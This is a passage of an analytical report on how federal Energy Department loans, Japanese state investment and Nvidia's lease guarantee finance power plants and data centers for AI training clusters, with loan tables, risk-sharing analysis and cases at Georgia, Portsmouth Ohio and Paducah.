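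The rules make a loan for a data center unlikely and a loan for chips even less likely. Section 1706 defines energy infrastructure as facilities for producing, processing, moving or generating energy or critical minerals, whereas a data center only consumes energy. Among projects that support electric supply, Department of Energy guidance favors those with a "robust and direct connection" to that supply.

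The law allows "repurposing" energy infrastructure, but the guidance ties industrial reuse to the 13 technologies listed in section 1703. This limits the argument a developer might make that a data center on the site of a closed power plant qualifies. One of the listed technologies is efficient end-use energy technology, so a new cooling system might qualify, though standard AI chips probably would not. The department describes its lists of examples as open-ended, so it has some room to decide otherwise.

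EDF does not appear to have tried to finance data centers or chips. The Department of Energy's list of loan announcements from August 2025 to November 2026 includes neither, though it does include power plants, transmission lines, a lithium project and a fertilizer plant. The six sectors that McClure named in August were oil and gas, nuclear energy, critical minerals, utilities, transmission and advanced manufacturing, and did not include data centers.

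Independent power producers can apply for EDF financing, and a new plant can qualify if it helps the grid meet demand. EDF could perhaps finance a plant that serves a single data center, and so fund most of a private cluster's power supply without lending anything for the cluster itself.

### Closed loans and conditional commitments

EDF usually announces a loan twice. It first announces a conditional commitment, which states that it intends to lend if the borrower meets certain technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions. It announces the loan again at the financial close, when both sides sign the final documents. The borrower can then draw the money in stages.

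| Borrower | Maximum amount | What the loan pays for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation (Crane, Pennsylvania) | $1.0 billion | Restart of an 835-megawatt nuclear reactor | Closed November 2025 |
| Georgia Power and Alabama Power | $26.5 billion | 5 GW of new gas plants, nuclear and hydropower upgrades, batteries, transmission | Closed February 2026 |
| AEP Texas | $3.26 billion | About 100 transmission projects | Closed July 2026 |
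| NextEra (Duane Arnold, Iowa) | $1.9 billion | Restart of a 615-megawatt nuclear reactor | Closed September 2026 |
| Alliant Energy (Iowa and Wisconsin) | $5.1 billion | 2.6 GW of new or upgraded capacity, including gas plants and storage | Closed October 2026 |
| Westinghouse and up to five partners | $17.5 billion | Parts for ten AP1000 nuclear reactors | Conditional, June 2026 |
| Constellation (eight nuclear plants) | $5.0 billion | Upgrades that add nearly 1.1 GW | Conditional, October 2026 |

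The conditional commitments total $22.5 billion. The table excludes gas plants planned for a data center at Portsmouth, Ohio, because Japan is to pay for them.

Some of these loans are more clearly connected to data centers than others. The Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page describes Crane as "powering data centers." The eight plants in the October commitment supply Amazon, Google and Meta, according to *Trump administration offers Constellation Energy $5 billion loan to expand nuclear power* (Sunil, 2026). In Texas, data centers share the new lines with factories and the oil and gas industry, according to Power Magazine's *World's Largest Energy Lender Steers Federal Financing Toward Baseload, Transmission, and Nuclear*. The evidence is weakest for Alliant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $5.1 Billion Loan to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026) is about bills and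 reliability, although Alliant Energy lists a planned $10 billion data center campus in Cedar Rapids, within its service area.

The AP1000 commitment is the furthest from producing electricity. It covers only components that take a long time to make, and the Department of Energy (2026) requires Westinghouse and its partner at each site to put in $500 million apiece before they can draw on the loan. If the five loans are equal and no one else contributes, each site would have $3.5 billion of federal debt and $1 billion of equity, which would put debt at 78 percent of the total, just under the legal limit. The plants could start up in the mid-2030s (S&P Global, 2026), which is too late for any cluster now under construction.

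Constellation may not have needed a federal loan to restart Crane. The restart will cost $1.6 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Constellation Gets $1 Billion Loan to Open Three Mile Island* (2025), so the $1 billion loan covers about 63 percent. Gregory Beard, who now directs EDF, said at the time that Constellation could have paid for the project itself, according to Asianet Newsable's *Constellation Energy stock jumps after hours on $1B DOE loan*, which cites CNBC. By his account, the loan lowered the cost of a project that could have gone ahead without it, although the department's guidance describes the program as help for projects that struggle to borrow on competitive terms.

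A new administration can change even a closed loan. EDF reviewed $104 billion of loans and commitments from the Biden administration, and Power Magazine reports that EDF has canceled or is canceling almost $30 billion of them and is revising another $53 billion. Alliant's loan began in January 2025 as a conditional commitment of just over $3 billion for wind power and batteries, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Announces Conditional Commitment to Alliant Energy to Improve Grid Resilience* (2025). The final loan is larger and includes gas plants.

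### From the Treasury to a data center in Georgia

The February 2026 package, the largest in the office's history, goes to two subsidiaries of Southern Company. Georgia Power can borrow up to $22.4 billion and Alabama Power about $4.1 billion. The Treasury supplies the money, and the Energy Department guarantees repayment. The utilities can draw on the loans until September 2033 as projects meet the department's conditions. The loans run for about 30 years.

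Some of the money could go to Plant Yates, southwest of Atlanta, where Georgia Power is adding three gas turbines. The Department of Energy's *Environmental Review for the Plant Yates Units 8-10 Combustion Turbines Project* (2026) treats the turbines as a project under the guarantee. The turbines will feed the grid that supplies data centers and everyone else. Data center owners pay Georgia Power under long contracts, and the utility repays the Treasury from its total revenue.

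No one can trace a particular federal dollar much further than this. A former official of the loan office told Latitude Media that it hardly matters which projects the money funds, because it is "all blended together under the umbrella of the utility." Beard told reporters that EDF would review every project individually, including those for the largest cloud companies' data centers. Both statements can be true, because EDF can control which bills the utility pays with the federal loan, but the utility then needs to borrow less elsewhere for its other projects.

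Georgia's regulators approved almost 10 GW of new capacity in 2025, nearly all of it to serve data centers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026). The expansion could cost as much as $60 billion, or about $6 billion per gigawatt. At that price, new power supply would add about 16 percent to Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion for a one-gigawatt cluster. EDF could lend for most of the $6 billion but not for the cluster itself.

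The loans make computing only slightly cheaper. According to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Largest Loan in Department History* (2026), they will save Southern more than $300 million a year in interest, or about 1.1 percent of the amount borrowed, once the utilities have drawn all the money. Southern has signed contracts to supply 10 GW to data centers and other large customers. Even if those customers received the whole saving, they would save only about $30 million a year per gigawatt, or 0.4 percent of the $8.5 billion that a one-gigawatt site costs to own and run each year.

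In return, the government receives interest and the utilities' assurance that customers will benefit. The department values that benefit at more than $7 billion over the life of the loans. The published terms give the government no computing time and no share in the utilities or data centers. The 10 GW would be enough for several frontier training clusters, but the data center owners will decide whether to link their chips for training or use them for something else.

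### Who pays for an unused power plant

If a data center closes early or never uses the power it ordered, its owner pays first. Southern's contracts with data centers last at least 15 years and set a minimum bill that the customer owes even if it uses little or no electricity. David Poroch, the company's chief financial officer, told analysts that these minimum bills cover at least the full yearly cost of serving the customer, including new plants, power lines and the cost of capital. Power Magazine reports that a customer who leaves early also owes a termination payment, for which Southern requires significant collateral.

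These contracts should protect other customers for 15 years if the data center's owner can pay. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all have contracts with Southern, almost certainly could. A small company that rents its only data center to an AI developer might have little to pay with beyond the collateral.

The federal loans last about twice as long as the shortest data center contracts. If Georgia Power borrowed $3 billion, half the cost of a gigawatt of new supply, at 5 percent and repaid it in equal yearly installments over 30 years, it would still owe $2.0 billion after 15 years. A data center on one of the shortest contracts could leave then without owing a termination payment, because its contract would be over. The power plant would still have value because another customer could use its electricity, so it is much better collateral than the chips in Friar's proposal.

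If no new customer appeared, Georgia Power would probably ask state regulators for permission to charge households and other businesses for the new capacity. Critics told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that some of this capacity is unnecessary and that residential customers could face higher bills if the expected data centers are not built. Rate freezes in Alabama through 2027 and in Georgia through 2028 would only delay any increase. If the regulators refused, Southern's shareholders would take the loss.

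Taxpayers would lose money only if the utility could not repay its debts, most likely because regulators had refused to let it recover a very large sum from customers. EDF relies on this order of losses when it approves loans, so the Treasury's main protection is the utility's right to charge its customers. In an example in the Department of Energy guidance, EDF considers a utility's regulatory approval to recover the cost of a transmission project sufficient to show a reasonable prospect of repayment.

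The Trump administration's answer to the risk for households is the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. It calls on technology companies to do five things, which the Department of Energy's *Powering America's AI Future* page lists:

- build, bring or buy new power supplies for their own demand
- pay for all the new power lines and other delivery upgrades they require
- negotiate separate rate structures
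- invest in local jobs and training
- coordinate with grid operators to make the grid more reliable

The first three would keep most of the cost of new power off household bills as long as the companies honored them. They would help less if a company went bankrupt or left when its contract ended. Households would then be protected only if the utility held enough collateral or had signed a contract as long as its own debt. Southern's 15-year contracts only partly meet that standard.

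### The loss record

EDF reports small losses. The Department of Energy's *Unleashing American Energy Infrastructure & Innovation* presentation gives these totals for the period from the office's creation in 2005 to June 30, 2026:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loans and guarantees issued | $126.3 billion |
| Money paid out to borrowers | $52.8 billion |
| Principal repaid | $17.8 billion |
| Interest paid | $6.9 billion |
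| Actual and estimated losses | $1.03 billion |

Losses come to 2.0 percent of the money paid out. (The same totals cast doubt on McClure's statement that EDF made about $100 billion of loans in its first year under the new name, since that would be most of what the office has issued in two decades.)

The presentation also claims a net gain of $5.87 billion for the federal budget, which is interest minus losses. According to a note, the interest figure leaves out what the Treasury paid to borrow the money, which makes the claim close to meaningless. If Treasury yields had averaged 3 percent and borrowers had paid three-eighths of a point more, only about $0.8 billion of the $6.9 billion in interest would have been left after the Treasury paid its lenders. That would not have covered the losses without income from risk charges.

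The 2 percent loss rate is also a weak guide to the new loans. By June 2026, borrowers had drawn less than half of the money EDF had promised, and they cannot default on money they have not drawn. The new portfolio is also concentrated, with the Georgia and Alabama package making up 21 percent of everything the office has issued. If Georgia Power drew its full $22.4 billion and defaulted, and the government recovered half, the loss would be $11.2 billion, almost 11 times all the losses to date. Such a default is very unlikely, but past losses contain no information about an event of this size.

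Loans that depend on AI demand could also default at the same time. EDF's earlier borrowers included an electric car maker and a solar panel manufacturer, which would probably have run into trouble for separate reasons. A collapse in demand for AI computing would reduce the need for new power in Georgia, Texas and Pennsylvania in the same year. Regulated utilities are still safer borrowers than young manufacturers, so losses to taxpayers could well stay below 2 percent. But that figure includes only the government's losses. If households in Georgia had to pay for an idle gas plant for 15 years and the utility repaid its loan on time, EDF would record no loss.

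## Portsmouth, Ohio: federal land, Japanese state money and a guarantee from Nvidia

A planned data center campus in Pike County, Ohio, is the closest any project comes to public financing of a named developer's training cluster. OpenAI will rent the campus, part of which will stand on Energy Department land. Japan has promised $33.3 billion for gas plants to supply it, and the county plans to exempt the buildings from property tax. No government has agreed to pay for the chips or to guarantee OpenAI's rent. In August 2026, Nvidia signed guarantees worth up to $105 billion, taking on much of the risk that OpenAI won't pay its rent.

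### The agreement of March 2026

The Portsmouth plant enriched uranium for weapons during the Cold War. The US government has since spent billions of dollars decontaminating the site and its hundreds of buildings, according to *Japan's SoftBank and AEP strike public-private deal for Ohio natural gas power* (Gardner, 2026). On March 20, 2026, the Energy Department announced that it was leasing land there to an affiliate of SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

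In a fact sheet published that day, the Department of Energy (2026) described plans for 10 GW of data centers and 10 GW of new power generation, at least 9.2 GW of it from natural gas. SB Energy also agreed to pay for $4.2 billion of high-voltage lines and substations, which it will build with the utility AEP Ohio.

The federal contribution is the land. The fact sheet gives neither the rent nor the length of the lease, so the size of any discount is unknown, but land is a small part of a cluster's cost. The campus also extends onto surrounding private land. *Beyond the PORTS Fence* (Salley, 2026) reports that Ohio's environmental agency received applications in October 2026 for six data center buildings and a gas plant there.

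In return, SB Energy will pay for a faster cleanup of the site, which would otherwise be a federal expense. It has also promised to offer spare generation and transmission capacity to the grid, and the campus will cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says the data center "could" support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, which is not a promise of computing time. The department has since sought developers for other former weapons sites.

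### A property tax exemption

The local subsidy is easier to measure than the federal one. A term sheet dated November 18, 2026 would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years (Pike County, 2026). In return, the company would pay the county, schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it builds all 17 planned buildings. Of this, $120 million is due by September 2029 whether or not any building is operating. The rest comes to about $5.4 million a year per building, or $92 million a year for all 17.

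Whether that is a good price depends on how much tax the buildings would otherwise have owed. At Epoch AI's $12 billion per gigawatt, land, buildings and utility works for 8 GW of computing equipment would cost $96 billion. Suppose a quarter of that counted as taxable property and the normal tax were 1.5 percent of its value a year. The full tax bill would be $360 million a year, and the exemption would save the project about $3.9 billion over 15 years after subtracting all the payments, or roughly 1 percent of the cost of the campus, including chips.

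The deal is not final. Salley (2026) reports in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day* that the county commissioners approved the term sheet the day it was completed, but that it is non-binding. The exemption would not apply to the power plants or the main transmission lines.

### How Japan's $550 billion works

Japan's money comes out of a trade deal. In 2025 Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States, and in exchange the Trump administration lowered its tariffs on Japanese goods. A memorandum that the two governments signed on September 4, 2025, sets out the procedure:

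1. An investment committee, which the US commerce secretary chairs, recommends projects after consulting a second committee with members from both countries.
2. The US president chooses the projects.
3. Japan then has at least 45 business days to provide the money. It may refuse, but the United States can respond by raising tariffs.
4. A separate company, which the US government or its nominee controls, holds each investment.
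5. The two governments split the project's free cash flow equally until Japan has received an agreed amount, which is meant to cover its contribution and interest. After that the United States takes 90 percent.

Two state institutions carry most of the financial risk on the Japanese side. The Japan Bank for International Cooperation (JBIC) is a state-owned bank that lends for government aims and can also buy shares. Nippon Export and Investment Insurance (NEXI) insures loans that commercial banks make abroad. If the borrower defaults, NEXI repays the bank and the Japanese state takes the loss. "Japanese funding" can therefore include private money guaranteed by the state.

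The arrangement is unusually favorable to the United States, which chooses the projects and takes most of the later profit while Japan supplies the cash. In November 2026, JBIC's chairman called for Japan to have more say.

The profit split could also make repayment slow. In an illustrative case, the Portsmouth gas plants earn $4 billion a year after running costs, and Japan receives half. Japan would need almost 17 years to recover $33.3 billion without interest, or about 37 years with 5 percent interest. At that rate, if the plants earned only $3 billion a year, Japan's half would not cover the interest. JBIC and the insured banks would be much safer if the project company had to repay its loans before the two governments divided any earnings.

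### Why the money goes to gas plants

Portsmouth is one of the largest projects under the deal, and its $33.3 billion is about 6 percent of the total pledge. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) puts Japan's backing for Portsmouth and two other groups of energy projects at more than $100 billion. The other two groups are gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania and small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama.

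The Energy Department assigns the $33.3 billion to 9.2 GW of gas generation, or $3.6 billion per gigawatt. Power plants are much better collateral than chips, which is one reason to lend for the plants instead, as with the Energy Department's own loans.

Japanese industry also has more to gain from power equipment. Rigzone's *AEP, SoftBank Ink Deal with US DOE* lists 21 prospective partners in the gas consortium that SoftBank has launched. The 12 Japanese ones include Hitachi, Toshiba, Mitsubishi Electric and the country's three largest banks. The chips, by contrast, will come from Nvidia, an American company. (Japan does subsidize computing at home, under separate programs.)

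Japan's contribution is large for a power project but small next to the cost of the campus. Nvidia puts total spending at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt (Hong, 2026, *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*). At that price, 8 GW would cost $400 billion to $480 billion, and Japan's $33.3 billion would cover 7 to 8 percent of it.

Possibly none of the $33.3 billion has been lent yet. The Energy Department's fact sheet gives the total but doesn't mention a signed loan, and the 21 companies in the consortium were only potential participants in March.

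### OpenAI's lease and the size of the campus

OpenAI became the tenant on August 17, 2026. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centers, and OpenAI will lease them for 20 years. (Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* gives the term as 10 years, but Nvidia's securities filing and press release both give 20.)

Press reports also give different sizes for the campus, mostly because they use different measures. Nvidia (2026) said in its press release that at least 10 GW of new generation would provide 8 "IT-GW," the power available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads presumably use most of the difference.

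| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10 GW | New power generation; the Energy Department also uses this figure for the data centers |
| 9.2 GW | The part of the generation that burns natural gas |
| 8 GW | Power for computing equipment in the whole campus |
| 4.25 GW | Power for computing equipment in the part that Nvidia has guaranteed |
| 3.75 GW | The remainder, which Nvidia may choose to guarantee later |
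| 0.8 GW | The first capacity, which OpenAI expects in 2028 |

Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia is backing the first 5 GW of a 10 GW campus. That is roughly consistent with the table, because 4.25 GW of computing equipment would need about 5.3 GW of generation at the same ratio. The county's 17 buildings are also consistent, because the nine data centers covered by Nvidia's guarantee average 0.47 GW each, and 17 buildings of that size would use 8 GW.

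The site is large enough for frontier training if OpenAI links enough of the chips. The first 0.8 GW might be too small, since the Stargate sites OpenAI had announced by late 2025 already averaged more than a gigawatt of planned capacity. Hong quotes OpenAI as saying it expected to use the capacity both to meet demand for AI and to keep its lead in research, so OpenAI will probably use the chips for both serving customers and training.

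### What Nvidia promised

In July, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Nvidia was weighing a $250 billion backstop and another $350 billion of financing for chips. Nvidia's shares fell about 4.5 percent during the day on the news, according to Hong. By August 14, the companies had reduced the guarantee to less than $120 billion, and three days later they settled on $105 billion.

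Nvidia signed a residual value guarantee, which is also common in car leases. The guarantor promises that an asset will be worth at least a certain amount. If the tenant leaves, the owner finds a new tenant or sells the asset, and the guarantor pays any shortfall.

Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, distinguishes sharply between backing the buildings and backing the rent, but the distinction is less clear in Nvidia's own documents. In its quarterly report of August 26, Nvidia (2026) described the guarantees as covering "defined portions of lease and power payments." The guaranteed value includes power and transmission costs as well as the data centers. Nvidia pays only if the tenant defaults, so the guarantee largely protects lenders against OpenAI's failure.

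Nvidia attached a standard form of the guarantee to the report, with some terms redacted. It works as follows:

- **Start.** There are nine phases, one for each data center, and each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins. Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028.
- **Trigger.** OpenAI's affiliate must become insolvent or fail to make certain payments, and SB Energy must have the right to end the lease and intend to use it.
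- **Nvidia's choices.** Nvidia can take over the lease itself or name another company to do so. It can also require SB Energy to look for a new tenant or a buyer, let the lease end, or put off the decision for up to a year while it makes certain payments.
- **Payment.** Nvidia owes roughly the guaranteed minimum value minus what SB Energy recovers from a new lease or a sale.
- **End.** A guarantee expires after 20 years at the latest. It ends sooner if OpenAI obtains a good enough credit rating or provides a bank guarantee, or if it ends the lease in a way that the contract allows.

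If a data center has a guaranteed value of $10 billion when OpenAI defaults, and SB Energy signs a new tenant whose lease is worth $7 billion, Nvidia would pay the $3 billion difference. SB Energy must also pursue OpenAI's parent company and claim on the tenant's insurance, and anything it collects reduces what Nvidia owes. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any payment, according to the August 17 filing quoted in Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026). However, OpenAI might repay very little if it were insolvent.

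The amount guaranteed falls over the life of each lease, so Nvidia may never owe the full $105 billion at once. If the nine phases were equal, opened six months apart and lost 5% of their guaranteed value each year, the total would peak at about $94 billion when the last phase opened. The actual schedule is unknown. Universal Asset Owners had expected the quarterly report to reveal the guaranteed values and the credit rating that would end the guarantee, but Nvidia redacted the rating and the loss formula and omitted the schedule of guaranteed values.

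Nvidia gets exclusive use of the site for its hardware for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, in which SoftBank and OpenAI already hold shares. The guarantee does not cover the chips. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, equipment for the first 4.25 GW would cost about $110 billion, which OpenAI or its partners still have to finance.

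### Nvidia's promise compared with a federal guarantee

According to the form of guarantee, SB Energy, the landlord, agreed to the lease "if and only if" Nvidia signed the guarantee. Nvidia said in its quarterly report that AI model makers have strong demand for computing but cannot yet get financing on the terms available to companies with an investment-grade credit rating (one that marks a borrower as fairly safe). It expected the largest cloud companies to secure sites without its help. This suggests that the financing problem is specific to particular developers rather than general to frontier clusters.

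A federal loan guarantee would have protected lenders more fully. The Energy Department's usual guarantee covers the whole debt, including money the borrower draws during construction. Nvidia pays the landlord, not the lenders, and generally only after a data center has met the contract's conditions for being ready for service. If construction stalls because gas turbines arrive late, lenders can't simply send Nvidia the bill. (The form does define a termination payment for the period before a building is ready, but Nvidia redacted its terms, so lenders may have some earlier protection.)

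The guarantors also differ in how likely they are to be able to pay. Nvidia had net income of $59.7 billion in the quarter to July 26, but data centers supplied 93 percent of its revenue, and its cash and debt securities of $56.6 billion were only about half of the $105 billion cap. The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that SB Energy would call on the guarantee just when the best-known AI developer had failed and demand for its flagship site was in doubt. Nvidia's sales would probably be falling at the same time. The federal government would lose tax revenue in such a slump, but it could still borrow to pay its debts.

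The private guarantee is better for taxpayers because Nvidia's shareholders would bear the loss from a default. With an illustrative 20 percent chance of default and recovery of half the guaranteed value, the expected loss on $105 billion would be $10.5 billion before discounting. That is more than ten times the $1 billion that Congress set aside in 2025 for the Energy Department's lending under section 1706.

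Nvidia's willingness to sign the guarantee also weakens the claim that only a government could take this risk. But Nvidia set a condition that a government would not, requiring OpenAI to use Nvidia hardware at the site for two decades even if a rival's chips become cheaper. A federal guarantee with an ordinary fee could have let OpenAI choose its own hardware.

### Who loses if OpenAI stops paying

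The losses depend on whether the data centers are ready when OpenAI defaults.

| Party | Default before a data center is ready | Default after it opens |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy | The money it has put into the unfinished building, unless another tenant takes over | Any value above Nvidia's guaranteed minimum |
| SB Energy's lenders | Whatever a sale of the unfinished building does not cover; they could also pay to finish it and might then be able to claim on the guarantee | Little, unless the debt exceeds the guaranteed value or Nvidia cannot pay |
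| Nvidia | Expected chip sales and part of its $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy | The shortfall after a new lease or sale, up to $105 billion for all nine data centers |
| Japan's state lenders | Part of their gas plant loans, if the plants cannot sell enough power elsewhere | The same, although Nvidia's guarantee covers some power payments |
| US government | Future profits from the gas plants and possibly some cleanup payments; it keeps its land | The same |

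Nvidia could owe $45 billion under quite ordinary assumptions. This would happen if OpenAI defaulted when the guaranteed value was $90 billion and new tenants would pay only half as much. Nvidia earned more than that in the quarter to July 26, but its earnings would also fall in a market where rents had halved.

Nvidia's guarantee may also protect the Japanese state. An affiliate of SB Energy will buy electricity for the campus, and the guaranteed value includes power costs. If that affiliate buys from the gas plants that Japan is financing, some of Nvidia's money would go toward repaying JBIC and the banks that NEXI insures. Japan's financing would still be at risk if the guarantee ended early or the campus never grew beyond 4.25 GW, because the gas plants are large enough to supply almost the whole 8 GW.

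If OpenAI failed, SoftBank would lose more than the table shows, because it is a major investor in OpenAI and also owns SB Energy. The failure would reduce the value of both holdings and make it harder for SoftBank to rescue the campus. Ohio's electricity customers also depend on SoftBank's financial strength. SB Energy has promised that the project will pay for its power plants and lines whether or not it uses them, but it can keep that promise only if it has the money.

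The US government has the least to lose because it has lent nothing, and its main risk is political. If the campus stalled, Washington would face pressure to find another tenant, perhaps a federal agency, because the site is on federal land and has a major ally's money in it. Lenders who expect Washington to find one already have a small implicit guarantee.

### The charge of circular financing

Critics call the deal circular because Nvidia is helping to pay for buildings that will hold its own chips. When a supplier finances its customers, its sales can look stronger than the demand from people who use the product. The Ohio guarantee is one of many such arrangements. According to its quarterly report, Nvidia had $99 billion of equity investments as of July 26 and had committed another $25 billion. It had also promised to buy up to $36 billion of computing from smaller cloud companies if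 other customers did not.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejected the charge that the deal was circular financing. "OpenAI will pay the lease," he wrote on X, as quoted by Axios. He argued that Nvidia was using its size and long view of the market to make the site possible, and that OpenAI could upgrade the chips there repeatedly.

Huang is right that the guarantee sends no money to OpenAI. If OpenAI pays its rent for 20 years, Nvidia will have spent nothing under it. But critics are asking what happens if OpenAI can't pay. Nvidia would then lose a customer and owe money to OpenAI's landlord. Universal Asset Owners adds that the value of the buildings also depends on demand for Nvidia's products.

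By a rough calculation, if Nvidia supplied all $110 billion of equipment for the first 4.25 GW, its gross margin of 75 percent would give it about $83 billion of gross profit. The guarantee is capped at $105 billion, so in the very worst case it could cost more than Nvidia earned on the first set of chips. That would require every building to open, OpenAI to default soon afterward and nobody else to want the space. A loss of a quarter or half of the cap seems a more realistic bad outcome, and Nvidia's gross profit on the chips would more than cover it.

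This circular financing affects public lenders too, although the guarantor is private. Nvidia's backing lets the campus grow larger than OpenAI's own credit could support, and the gas plants Japan is financing are being sized to match. A government that lends only for "ordinary" power plants can therefore end up depending on the same AI revenue as Nvidia.

### Doubts about the gas plants

The project could become the largest gas plant ever built in the United States, according to Marshall and Camacho. Gearino (2026) reports in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* that analysts saw more potential problems than benefits in the plan.

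The project's size makes it hard to coordinate. The plants need turbines, a new interstate gas pipeline and new high-voltage lines, and a delay in any one would hold up the rest. SB Energy would also have trouble finding other buyers for so much electricity in one corner of Ohio if the data centers came late or not at all.

The Energy Department replies that the partners have already secured equipment with long delivery times, "including high-voltage electrical equipment." That helps with the transmission lines, but the department does not mention turbines. In its fact sheet, the department also presents the new lines and spare capacity as a benefit to the whole region. That benefit would give the project some value without OpenAI, and the $4.2 billion of transmission is the part most likely to hold its value.

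OpenAI expects to supply the first stage's 800 MW largely from AEP's existing infrastructure, and needs the new power plants only for later stages. A long delay at the gas plants would therefore not stop the campus from opening in 2028, but could leave the campus at about a tenth of its planned size.

### Construction and financing by November 2026

Officials held a ceremonial groundbreaking in the spring, and in August *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) described a six-year construction project. In a permit application reported on November 17, SB Energy halved the proposed project area because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). According to the county's term sheet of November 18, construction of the data centers was still expected to begin in 2026.

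The investments in SB Energy reported in August would cover little of the cost. Nvidia's $1.5 billion came months after OpenAI and SoftBank had invested $1 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). At Epoch AI's price, land, buildings and utility works for the first 4.25 GW would cost $51 billion. Even if all $2.5 billion went to Portsmouth, it would cover only about 5 percent of that. The rest would have to come from SoftBank, other investors or lenders, who can generally rely on Nvidia's guarantee only once there are finished data centers to lease. The fall in AI shares that began at the end of October could make this money harder to raise.

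## Other clusters planned on Energy Department land

The Energy Department wants to repeat its Ohio arrangement at other nuclear sites, leasing land to companies that pay for their own data centers and power plants. It has chosen developers for sites in Kentucky and South Carolina and turned down proposals for Tennessee. Neither chosen developer appears to have signed a lease. The department has offered no money for these projects, so the subsidy is whatever the land, its grid connection and faster permits are worth.

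### How the department chose the sites

President Biden started the program with an executive order on AI infrastructure on January 14, 2025. He told the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land that companies could lease, at their own expense, for frontier AI data centers. The Trump administration kept the idea, and in April the Energy Department asked companies for information about 16 possible sites, aiming to have data centers running by the end of 2027. In July, Trump replaced Biden's order with one on faster permits.

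On July 24, 2025, the department picked four of the 16 sites. GAIN's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025) lists them as Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Each of the four then held its own competition. The Ohio site was not among them, although it was the first to get a developer.

| Site | Developer | Stage reached | First operation |
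|---|---|---|---|
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield (data center) and NextEra (power) | Chosen in July 2026; lease still unsigned in late August | Data center as early as 2028, gas plant as early as 2032 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | Chosen in July 2026 to negotiate a lease | No date announced |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | Department turned down all proposals | None |
| Idaho | None announced | Call for applications in September 2025 | None |

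No project, including the Ohio campus, is likely to meet the original 2027 target.

### What a developer gets and what it must bring

Under the Idaho call for applications, the applicant pays for everything, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). The applicant must build, operate and eventually dismantle the project, and reach its own agreements with utilities to connect new power plants. The department identified about 44,000 acres of available land.

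According to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025), the department expected projects to be viable without direct government funding, but applicants to the call could also discuss selling the department power or data services. A long contract for either would be a purchase commitment, which would be more valuable than the land.

Faster permits are the second attraction. On May 4, 2026, almost three months before it announced a developer for Paducah, the department approved the planned lease of 785 acres there under a categorical exclusion, the lightest form of federal environmental review (U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-270971* (2026)). The approval covers only the land transfer, not construction. The department issued another exclusion at the same site for clearing and grading by General Matter, a uranium enrichment company that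 has already leased 100 acres (U.S. Department of Energy's *CX-271063* (2026)). Brookfield will probably also need further reviews, and a data center with a large gas plant nearby is harder to exclude from a full study than clearing and grading.

Federal land may also help developers get around local opponents, which is one of the administration's aims according to a news story excerpted in SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). Counties generally have little zoning power over federal land, but they may have more over power plants and lines on private land next to it.

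### Paducah: 1.2 GW of computing without a named user

The Paducah plant enriched uranium until 2013. On July 29, 2026, the department announced that the investment firm Brookfield would develop and operate a data center campus there and that the power company NextEra would build and own up to 2 GW of gas plants and 2.6 GW of batteries. The campus could draw up to 1.8 GW, of which a little over 1.2 GW would reach the computing equipment. (A Reuters report, BNN Bloomberg's *NextEra, Brookfield plan US$100 billion data centre at U.S. uranium site* (2026), describes the 1.8 GW as electricity for the grid, but it is the campus's own maximum demand.)

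It is unclear what the parties signed that day. *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) reports that they "signed a partnership," but Brookfield's *DOE Site in Western Kentucky Revitalized with Data Center Campus* states that the project is still "subject to negotiation and execution of definitive documentation." On August 4, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Announces New American Energy Hub at Paducah Site* (2026) referred to "leased land." Three weeks later, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department still had to complete and sign data center leases at both Paducah and Portsmouth. The Ohio lease that the department announced in March may therefore have been unfinished five months later.

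Brookfield has not named an AI developer as a customer. Paducah American Energy Hub's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions only "America's most advanced artificial intelligence companies" as expected users. The tenant's identity matters more for financing than the land does, because data center lenders rely mainly on the tenant's rent.

The $100 billion price also seems high for the planned equipment. At Epoch AI's $38 billion per gigawatt, 1.2 GW of computing would cost about $46 billion, including chips. The gas plants would add about $7 billion at the Ohio project's cost per gigawatt, and the batteries a few billion more. Brookfield may be assuming higher prices or counting replacement chips. The figure may also cover more than Paducah, since Brookfield's chief executive, Bruce Flatt, called the site "the seed of our plan to invest $100 billion in AI infrastructure."

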